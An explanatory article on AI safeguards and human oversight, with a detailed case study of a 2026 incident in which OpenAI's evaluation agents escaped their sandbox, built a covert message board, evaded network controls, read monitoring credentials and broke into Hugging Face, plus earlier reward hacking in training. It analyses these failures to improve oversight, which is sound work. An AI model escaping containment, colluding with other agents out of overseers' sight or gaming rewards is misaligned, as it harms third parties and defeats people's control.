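# Technical AI safeguards and the organisations that must interpret and enforce them

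## Technical safeguards and the six steps from a warning to an action

Companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems use technical safeguards, which are measures in or around a system that prevent, detect or limit harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists filters on what a model reads and writes, programs that inspect its internal computations, restrictions on what it can access, and people who can override its decisions. Some of these measures stop a harmful action on their own, but many only produce a signal, and the harm goes ahead unless somebody notices the signal, understands it, has the authority to act on it and acts in time. The protection they give therefore depends on an organisation as well as on software. Researchers have studied versions of this problem for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial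 production.

### Blocking and reporting safeguards

A blocking safeguard stops an action without waiting for a person to work out what went wrong. A circuit breaker cuts the current when a wire overloads, and a microwave oven shuts off when its door opens. A reporting safeguard only produces a signal for people to act on. A smoke alarm doesn't put out a fire, and the oil light on a dashboard doesn't stop the engine. A driver who assumes the bulb is faulty and keeps driving can ruin the engine.

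Four common AI safeguards are sandboxes, classifiers, monitors and evaluations. A sandbox is a computing environment that restricts what an AI system can do to the outside world, for instance by denying it internet access. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that sorts text or actions into categories such as harmless and harmful. A monitor checks a running system's inputs, outputs, actions or written reasoning for signs of trouble. An evaluation is a systematic test, before or after release, of what a system can do and how it behaves.

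A sandbox blocks actions, while an evaluation only reports results. Classifiers and monitors can do either, depending on what their output triggers. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that finds a risk in a running system can log it, filter the content, flag the activity or shut the system down. A classifier is blocking if its "harmful" label cuts off the reply, but only reporting if the label adds an entry to a queue that a safety team reads later. The classifier's code and accuracy are the same in both cases, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

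Approval prompts belong with the reporting safeguards, although they are partly automatic. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision, may have to ask before it deletes a folder. The agent pauses automatically, but a person decides whether the deletion goes ahead. The prompt has one advantage over an alarm, because the agent won't delete the folder if nobody responds.

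### The six steps

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent maintain its servers, and one night the agent starts copying patient records to an outside address. The hospital has a monitor, but six things have to go right for it to protect the records.

1. Coverage: the monitor watches the place where the copying happens. If it reads the agent's commands on the main server but not on the backup server, there may be nothing to see.
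2. Detection: the monitor picks out the copying as suspicious and raises an alert.
3. Attention: somebody opens the alert.
4. Interpretation: that person recognises a leak, and does not mistake it for the nightly backup.
5. Decision: someone with the authority to stop the agent decides to stop it.
6. Execution: the stop works, and works before the records are gone.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, makes a similar division into five preconditions. The relevant information must be available; the people in charge must notice it and interpret it correctly; they must be able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness; and a workable intervention must exist. The list has no separate entry for a machine that raises the alert, because supporting technology is optional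 in the framework. Making detection a separate step makes it possible to compare the value of a better detector with that of a better-prepared team.

### The chance that a warning prevents harm

That comparison needs a formula. For a given hazard,

P(harm prevented) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where p₁ is the probability of coverage, p₂ the probability of detection given coverage, p₃ the probability of attention given coverage and detection, and so on up to p₆, the probability of successful execution given that all five earlier steps succeeded.

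The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds even when the steps depend on one another, because each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Independence matters only for the shortcut of measuring each step separately on all cases and multiplying the averages.

In an invented case, a team opens 90% of its alerts by day and would read 90% of them correctly. At night, when it is tired and short of staff, both figures fall to 30%. If equal numbers of alerts arrive by day and by night, both averages are 60%, and multiplying them, as the shortcut does, gives 36%. But the team opens and correctly reads 45% of alerts, the average of 81% by day and 9% by night. The chain rule gives the same figure. Three quarters of the opened alerts come from the day shift, so the team reads 75% of the opened ones correctly, and 0.6 × 0.75 is 0.45. The shortcut can also overestimate,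 for example when the people who open the most alerts only skim them. Getting a usable value for interpretation requires testing staff on the alerts that would reach them, under the conditions in which they would read them.

Suppose the success rates are 0.95 for coverage, 0.95 for detection, 0.9 for attention, 0.6 for interpretation, 0.7 for decision and 0.9 for execution. These values are made up for illustration. Their product is about 0.31, so roughly seven hazards in ten get through, even though no single step fails more than four times in ten. A perfect detector would raise the product only to 0.32, while raising interpretation from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.46.

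When one factor changes, the product changes by the same percentage. Raising a factor from 0.95 to 1 therefore increases the result by about 5%, while raising one from 0.6 to 0.9 increases it by 50%. Even with perfect coverage and detection, the result could not exceed 0.34, the product of the other four steps. This does not mean that people matter more than technology in general. If detection had been 0.3, raising it to 0.95 would have tripled the result, and the hospital should have bought a better monitor before training anyone. The largest possible gain always comes from improving the weakest step, but the formula does not include the cost of doing so.

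The six steps also describe only a single pass, whereas Gaube and colleagues model human oversight as a loop in which people watch, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then watch the effect. A hazard that lasts may set off several warnings. Three warnings, each with an independent 0.31 chance of success, would prevent the harm about two times in three. The independence assumption does matter here. If the team either understands this type of alert or never does, three warnings succeed only 53% of the time, because repeating an alert does not help a team that cannot understand it.

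Second chances can also come from outside the path, as when a colleague spots the problem or a bank reverses a fraudulent payment the next day. The formula counts a late stop as a failure, even though it may still save half the records. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A more sensitive detector catches more real hazards, but it may produce more alerts than staff can handle and so lower the value for attention. Changing one factor can therefore change others.

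### Oversight and control

The six steps begin with watching and end with acting, and writers on AI often use one word for both. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight. In their usage, control is operational and limits or stops what the system does before or during an event, as a programmed limit does. Oversight, which includes accident reports, either belongs to policy and governance or takes place after the event. It often works by finding failures, repairing the damage or giving people a reason to prevent the next failure.

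They add that oversight can prevent harm only when combined with a control. An anomaly detector alerts a person, who then needs a way to intervene. Testers who attack a system before its release may find a flaw, but somebody still has to fix it or watch for it. In these terms, a blocking safeguard is a control, while a reporting safeguard is a form of oversight and still needs a control to prevent harm.

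The two pairs of terms do not match perfectly. Manheim and Homewood count a person who approves each action in real time as a form of control, but warn that this may give an automated process only the appearance of human control. The classification also depends on how one defines the system's boundary. A factory line with a quality inspector at the end can be seen as an automated system under oversight or as a larger system that includes a human. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, and ask managers to state which risk the arrangement addresses and how.

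They argue that oversight can be worth having even if it prevents nothing today, because it gives managers an incentive to reduce risk in advance, helps a firm avoid repeating a failure and warns other firms. The six-step product leaves out these benefits because it covers only one hazard and one chance to stop it.

### What a person needs in order to oversee a system

Many writers use "human oversight" in a broader sense, for people who watch an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in roughly this sense and argues that such a person reduces risk if and only if they meet four conditions.

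Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the power to disregard a ranking may be enough for a tool that ranks university applicants. Someone who can only observe has no causal power. Neither does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or raising objections that the workplace ignores by default. An option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, still counts.

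Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result instead of checking it, reduces this access.

Self-control means that the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Both fatigue and tedium undermine it. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails because of the job rather than the person doing it.

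Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. Malice obviously violates this condition, but in an ordinary office a conflict of roles is more likely, as when a recruiter must invite only the best-scoring candidates and also correct the scores for unfairness. Managers have some influence even over intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and on research into how people experience their work, suggests that a motivating job could make appropriate intentions more likely.

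Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, and they define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a reviewer without causal power or knowledge is not morally responsible for the harm that gets past, whatever the employer's job description says, though they warn against reading this as a legal claim. Gaube and colleagues describe the same situation as an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm. Such oversight is nominal, meaning that a procedure provides for it but the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome.

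The four conditions rest on conceptual argument, and no experiment has yet shown that people who meet them prevent more harm. Sterz and colleagues also don't specify how much of each condition is enough, since effectiveness comes in degrees and how much is needed depends on the setting.

A more practical difficulty is that the definition describes one person. In a company, the analyst who understands the alert and the director who can stop the system are usually different people, so neither may be effective alone. They can be effective together if escalation works, so that the warning reaches the people with the authority or expertise to deal with it. But when two people share the work, each may leave the problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk between two official overseers when they applied their framework to an AI hiring system and wrote down the roles.

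### Three positions on how much the organisation matters

One position is that safeguards are only as good as the organisation around them. One reason for it is that, in the worked example, no improvement in the monitor can raise the result above 0.34 while the four human steps stay at those values. Manheim and Homewood add that firms have incentives to hide failures, or not to look very hard for them, so whether some forms of oversight achieve anything depends on their safety culture. If this position is right, strong safeguards should regularly fail in badly run companies.

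The opposing position is that better technology can make organisational weakness matter little. A clearer alert can improve the steps that people still carry out, and a blocking safeguard acts without waiting for someone to notice, understand and decide. Engineers already control fuel injection in cars this way because it runs too fast for human supervision. But Manheim and Homewood argue that such limits can suffice without people only if the designers specify in advance the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits have to apply. Although this is routine for a fuel pump, they doubt that anyone can do it yet for an AI agent with open-ended tasks.

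A third position is that the dependence varies with the type of safeguard. Programmed limits fail when the specification has gaps or an attacker gets round them, while human control fails when people tire, lose skill or are slow to recognise trouble. On this view, a weak organisation undermines a sandbox mainly when people set it up, change it or grant exceptions to it, but weakens the response to every alert. The second and third positions differ on whether a blocking safeguard, once installed, keeps working under poor management or decays along with everything else the managers neglect.

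## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, step by step

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 bears on that disagreement, because a sandbox failed and the company was slow to act on several warnings. OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. Some of the agents got out of their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI handled the incident comes from the company's own technical report, released on 26 August 2026.

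### The test and its safeguards

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a piece of software with a particular flaw and has to write a working attack. OpenAI runs tests like this to find out which safeguards a model will need. To measure the models' full ability, it left out the filters that block hacking requests in its public products. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that help keep its commercial agents within bounds. Most of the damage came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

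Without those measures, OpenAI relied mainly on the sandbox. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal service that could reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face by using login credentials left exposed on the web and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

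### Signals before the breach

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the package service, asking other agents for a file it could not find. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, which turned the service into a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. Around the same time, OpenAI writes, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team made of this or whom it told. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone in Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI knew about the internet access as early as late May. It is more exact to say that a team inside OpenAI knew, because the leaders who handled the next stage of the problem still did not know about the board in July.

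On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network. Although this diagnosis was fairly complete, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

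The agents kept their access for another week, and late on 4 July their traffic brought the package service down. Another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with other signs of a serious compromise. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw behind the June takeover and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. They also reported the flaw to the manufacturer. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

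### The breach and its discovery

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt service. By that afternoon they also had a new message board. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

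The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for several of its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, blaming an autonomous system of AI agents. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

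On 19 July at 12:03, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of the package service's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took control of one of the underlying machines.

The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored online, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

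### Where the responses broke down

The six steps distinguish between failures that press accounts tend to treat as one. For instance, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them, two faults that need different remedies.

| Signal | Where the response broke down |
|---|---|
| Late May: staff notice the message board and the internet access | After attention: the leaders who later ran the response did not know about the board |
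| 27 June: alert about network scanning | Interpretation and decision: responders found the source, missed its significance and let the run continue |
| 5 July: alert after the outage | Interpretation: responders repaired the service but did not grasp what the agents' cooperation meant |
| 8 to 18 July: OpenAI reports no alert | Coverage: the monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running |
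| 19 July: alert about credentials | Execution: responders began stopping the runs after five and a half hours |

The coverage failure is the easiest to establish. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read the reasoning a model writes out and look for signs of unwanted behaviour. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. But OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". People familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation run on a separate system that OpenAI does not monitor by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. As a result, agents that had instructions to hack and few other safeguards got less of this monitoring than the coding agents OpenAI's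 staff used.

The security tool provided some coverage, since it raised alerts on 27 June and 19 July. It is unclear why it raised none during the attack. It may not have monitored the routes the agents used, which would be another gap in coverage, or it may have monitored them and flagged nothing, which would be a failure of detection.

Responders investigated the alert of 27 June and traced it to the right source, but they apparently missed that agents in supposedly separate environments were cooperating and getting past their restrictions. OpenAI has not said why the advice was to let the run continue. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym tells agents to hack, so signs of hacking there can look like the test working as intended. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several kinds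 of specialist.

It is hard to tell from outside whether staff misjudged the danger or saw it but felt unable to interrupt the research, since both would have left much the same record. Training would help in the first case, and clear authority to stop a run would help in the second.

The response of 5 July seems to have succeeded in dealing with a compromised server, but it failed to address a group of agents that kept finding ways out. Responders noticed and understood the server problem, took the server offline and replaced it, all within about a day of the outage. The agents then went back to the same kind of test with the same incentives. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

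On 19 July every step of the response worked, but too slowly. A few hours would be a respectable response time against a human intruder, who has to read, think and sleep, but in that time the agents moved from one service to the machine it ran on. OpenAI has since promised tools that halt evaluations faster. On 9 November, on its *Safety* news page, it announced Control Room, which is one of those tools, or at least something close to it.

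### Would an earlier stop have prevented the breach?

Stopping the June run would probably not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it belonged to runs that started after the rebuild, and they got out through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about on 27 June. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to suspend this kind of evaluation until it had either isolated the agents properly or worked out why they kept escaping.

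That makes the restart on 7 July look like a more damaging decision than the advice of 27 June. By then OpenAI had the May sightings, the June diagnosis and proof of an administrator-level takeover, though these were scattered among its teams. It restarted within two days of opening the security incident, and agents were back on the internet at most about a day after that.

Action in late May might have done more, because the model was still being trained. OpenAI notes that the July agents came from a model it had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Closing both in May could have changed what that model learned, although nobody can say by how much.

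OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post it published the same day, it writes "should" instead of "could". It acknowledges hindsight in both, which is fair, because a list of the five signals leaves out everything else the responders saw in those weeks.

### The technical explanation and the organisational one

One technical explanation is that the agents were better at breaking out than anyone had planned for. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined flaws the company didn't know about. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent found a way around them. The July escape relied on a different flaw from the June takeover, so the repairs made on 5 and 6 July could not have stopped it.

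Training explains why the agents tried at all. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that the model had earned rewards for probing and exploiting its surroundings. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent took over the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Behaviour like this and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

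ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI was giving these tasks, which may have had no proper solution, to agents that had learned to look for improper ones. The missing safeguards made matters worse. OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own test.

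These facts explain well why the first escape happened, and why it happened with this particular model. They do not explain why the run continued after 27 June, why the evaluations restarted so quickly, why monitors that OpenAI already owned were not running, or why leaders in July did not know about a message board that a team had seen in May. Explaining those requires looking at the organisation. Some people at OpenAI had the relevant knowledge but did not treat it as a reason to stop, and it did not reach the people who could have used it.

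The organisational reading has weaknesses too. It makes the right decision look more obvious than it could have been, and it assumes that a better-run company would have contained agents with these abilities. According to The Decoder, an unnamed employee told *TIME* that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that nobody could patch every route a creative AI might find. If so, better communication would have shortened this incident, but another could still happen.

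One case from the same summer suggests that OpenAI could stop a model when staff saw trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a different model after it failed in new ways, and restored limited access only after adding safeguards. So the inaction in June did not come from a general unwillingness to interrupt work. But in that case a limited number of employees were using the model themselves, whereas METR found that the July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. Staff can more easily notice misbehaviour in a model that they or their colleagues are using than in one run among thousands.

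Outside experts divided along similar lines in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, which gathered their views in July, before the details were public. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos thought the sandbox inadequate and wanted the tests cut off from the internet entirely. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University attributed the episode to OpenAI being "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". He also pointed out that the logs in such a test are too much for one person to follow, and suggested having language models read them.

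Pilling was asking for a stronger blocking safeguard. But OpenAI had kept a route to the outside because agents needed software packages to do their tasks. Somebody chose that compromise, and somebody chose to remove the commercial safeguards without adding monitors in their place, so several of the technical causes were also management decisions. The unknown flaws were not management decisions, and good management would not have revealed all of them in advance.

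On the evidence so far, the technical reading better explains the first escape, and the organisational reading explains why the escapes continued. The sandbox first failed because its designers had not foreseen the attacks, and managers had not obviously neglected it. It stayed weak because the people who learned of the failure did not get it redesigned. This matters to the disagreement over blocking safeguards, because such a safeguard can work without anyone's attention until it fails, but its repair then depends on the same reporting path as other safeguards.

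The strength of this conclusion depends on OpenAI's honesty about its own staff. METR checked what the agents did, but its review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs. The details most damaging to OpenAI, such as the advice of 27 June, come from the company itself. It has little reason to invent them, though it may have left out others.

### Replaying the incident with new monitors

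OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a layered monitoring system that the company had expanded since July. OpenAI tested the system by replaying the agents' recorded activity with the new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, as Business Today reports, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In August, the company had claimed that its updated monitors would have given more than a day's warning.

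These figures are hard to match with OpenAI's timeline. The agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after the first event would have come about 76 hours before the second. "More than 30 hours" is technically true of 76, but it would understate the gap considerably. OpenAI may be counting from a later escape, perhaps the one on the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its virtual machine and then got past the network controls.

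The choice of starting point matters because by the evening of 9 July agents had already taken over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and were using a stranger's account at another service to store files. An alert that night would have come before the Hugging Face intrusion but after these two. That timing would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, that responders could have interrupted the activity "well before our models were able to access external services".

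The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI also knew what the agents had done before it tested whether its monitors would notice. For its August review of old training records, it had adjusted a monitor to catch more of the behaviour seen in the incident. If the October system included some of that work, it had an advantage it would not have against an unfamiliar failure.

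A replay can test coverage and detection, but it cannot test whether responders would stop an expensive experiment in the middle of the night. OpenAI's belief that its staff would have intervened in time is therefore an untested prediction. The nearest evidence is the alert of 27 June, which gave responders two weeks' warning and the correct source, yet they let the run continue. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The rule addresses the right weakness, but a replay cannot show whether staff will follow it.

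### The September escape

A real case occurred before OpenAI published the replay. In September a model in a training run used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI says the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The company then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days and that training resumed on 1 October.

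In July, more than 11 days had passed between the first outside contact and the alert that led to a stop. The September result is also better evidence than the replay because it involved monitoring an escape still under way, through a different opening from the one in July, and people had to respond to it. All six steps appear to have worked, although the sandbox had again failed to hold the model.

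These times also come from OpenAI, and a success that a company chooses to publish is little evidence of how often its monitors miss something. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring from outside, but only the version in place until 21 July, not the later changes. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the coding-agent traffic the monitoring was supposed to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

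Better monitors may not be the only reason for the faster response. Between July and September OpenAI had also changed its escalation rules, and its staff had just been publicly embarrassed by this kind of event. An alert about an agent reaching the internet would have worried anyone at the company that month. One case cannot show whether people will respond as quickly after a quiet year.

The September escape also happened during frontier training, the only part of OpenAI's work with round-the-clock alerts, according to Diario TI. It reports that false alarms have kept the company from running such alerts everywhere, and that other alerts are limited to working hours or, for internal coding agents, switched off. The July agents, by contrast, were in an evaluation, and they broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday.

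## Why people miss the errors of automated systems they supervise

Even when an alert desk is staffed day and night, the person on duty may not see what is wrong when a warning arrives. Psychologists usually explain missed errors by four mechanisms: attention fades during a long watch, people look less often at a system that seems to be working, they follow its advice without checking it, and they lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake. Most of the experiments used flight simulators or medical images, so they are better evidence of how such failures arise than of how often they happen to people who watch AI agents.

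### Fading attention and complacency

In the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more targets as their watch went on. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and reported it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key when they saw it take a double step. The task never got harder, but they caught fewer of the double steps after the first half hour. This decline in vigilance is a risk for anyone who watches for rare signals, including an analyst who reads the logs of an AI agent that behaves well for weeks at a time.

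Complacency means watching a system too little because it appears to need no watching. A complacent person may be busy with something else rather than bored. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Its 40 subjects each completed four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout for some subjects, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

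After about 20 minutes, subjects with the unchanging routine were much worse at catching its failures than those with the variable one. Some of the unchanging routines performed poorly, so a good record cannot fully explain this, and a steady pattern may be enough to make people stop looking. When subjects only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected them very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could see the failures, but when they also had to steer an aircraft, their attention went to the steering.

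Over a full shift, a reviewer who does nothing except watch may miss errors through boredom instead of complacency. The sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Mackworth's volunteers took to start fading, so they are not enough to conclude that reviewers should have no other task.

### Following the machine

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, if the hospital's monitor raises no alert while the agent copies patient records, the night engineer might never look at the traffic. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The engineer would make this error by restarting a healthy server on the monitor's recommendation without looking at the server first.

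Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, following a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map never did.

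Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. But the aid concentrated their remaining errors in the cases where it failed, which are the cases an organisation employs a human supervisor to catch.

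Students relied on the aid more heavily than their own estimates of its accuracy justified. They thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%, so excessive trust does not fully explain the result. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map.

Professional pilots are vulnerable too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of computerised aircraft in a simulator and found that the pilots, when describing their decisions, tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An investigator who relies on interviews alone may therefore conclude that people checked more than they did. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, that both depend on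 where people direct their attention, and that both can affect experts.

### Loss of skill

The fourth mechanism is loss of practice, which the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. Operators who no longer do the work get out of practice, but they still need their skills for the rare, hardest cases. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase how much training operators need.

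Direct evidence from AI is scarce. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, found only one study (Budzyń et al., 2025). It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

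The comparison covered 1,443 examinations, but patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Sánchez points out that differences in patients or season, or a longer trend, could explain part of the fall. For instance, if doctors began using the software on higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The study also doesn't show whether doctors lost an ability or just got used to having the software search for them.

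*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues more broadly that better AI weakens oversight, because each task a person hands over removes a chance to practise the judgement that oversight requires. The reasoning is plausible and close to Bainbridge's, but a three-month comparison of 19 doctors is limited evidence for a claim about every profession.

### When skipping the check makes sense

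A reviewer who skips a check may also be making a reasonable choice. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the reviewer's own loss if an error gets through, and c the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, the reviewer gains from it only when

p × L > c

Suppose a system gets one output in 1,000 wrong, a check takes five minutes, and a missed error gives the reviewer 600 minutes of extra work. The reviewer's expected saving from a check is 600/1,000, or 0.6 minutes, so the reviewer skips it. If the organisation loses 60,000 minutes to the same error, its expected saving is 60 minutes, far more than the five minutes the check takes.

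Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above c/L, which is 1 in 120 for the reviewer and 1 in 12,000 for the organisation. When the error rate is between these two thresholds, the organisation needs a check that the reviewer has no personal reason to make, even if neither is lazy or biased.

Making the system more accurate can leave the organisation worse off. At an error rate of 1 in 100, the reviewer can expect to save six minutes by checking an output, so the reviewer checks everything and the organisation loses five minutes per output. If the developer then reduces the rate to 1 in 1,000, the reviewer sensibly stops checking, and the organisation's expected loss rises to 60 minutes per output.

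Real checks also miss errors. If a check finds only half of them, the expected saving is halved, and the error rate must reach 1 in 60 before checking is worthwhile. Reviewers who lose skill therefore find fewer errors and have less reason to check. Time limits have a similar effect. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to review an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

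It is hard to say how much of Skitka's result this calculation explains. Glancing at a gauge takes very little effort, and her students believed nearly one instruction in five was wrong, which suggests bias. But mistakes had almost no consequences for them, so even a small effort may not have seemed worthwhile.

Merely telling reviewers that they are accountable, to make them feel more of the organisation's loss, has had disappointing results. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but that comparison was made after the fact, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes similar findings in hiring, where reminding users that the final decision was theirs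 did not help, but showing them a candidate's ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. This is possibly because a reminder leaves the consequences of an error unchanged, while separate ratings make a doubtful recommendation easier to check.

### Doctors and image-reading AI

The most detailed experiments on how people handle wrong advice from AI come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

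| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. Sánchez cautions against expecting drops of this size in a clinic. The system was fake, no patient depended on the ratings, and 12 errors in 40 are far more than a system in clinical use would make. However, rare errors could be harder to catch because reviewers would have less reason to look for them.

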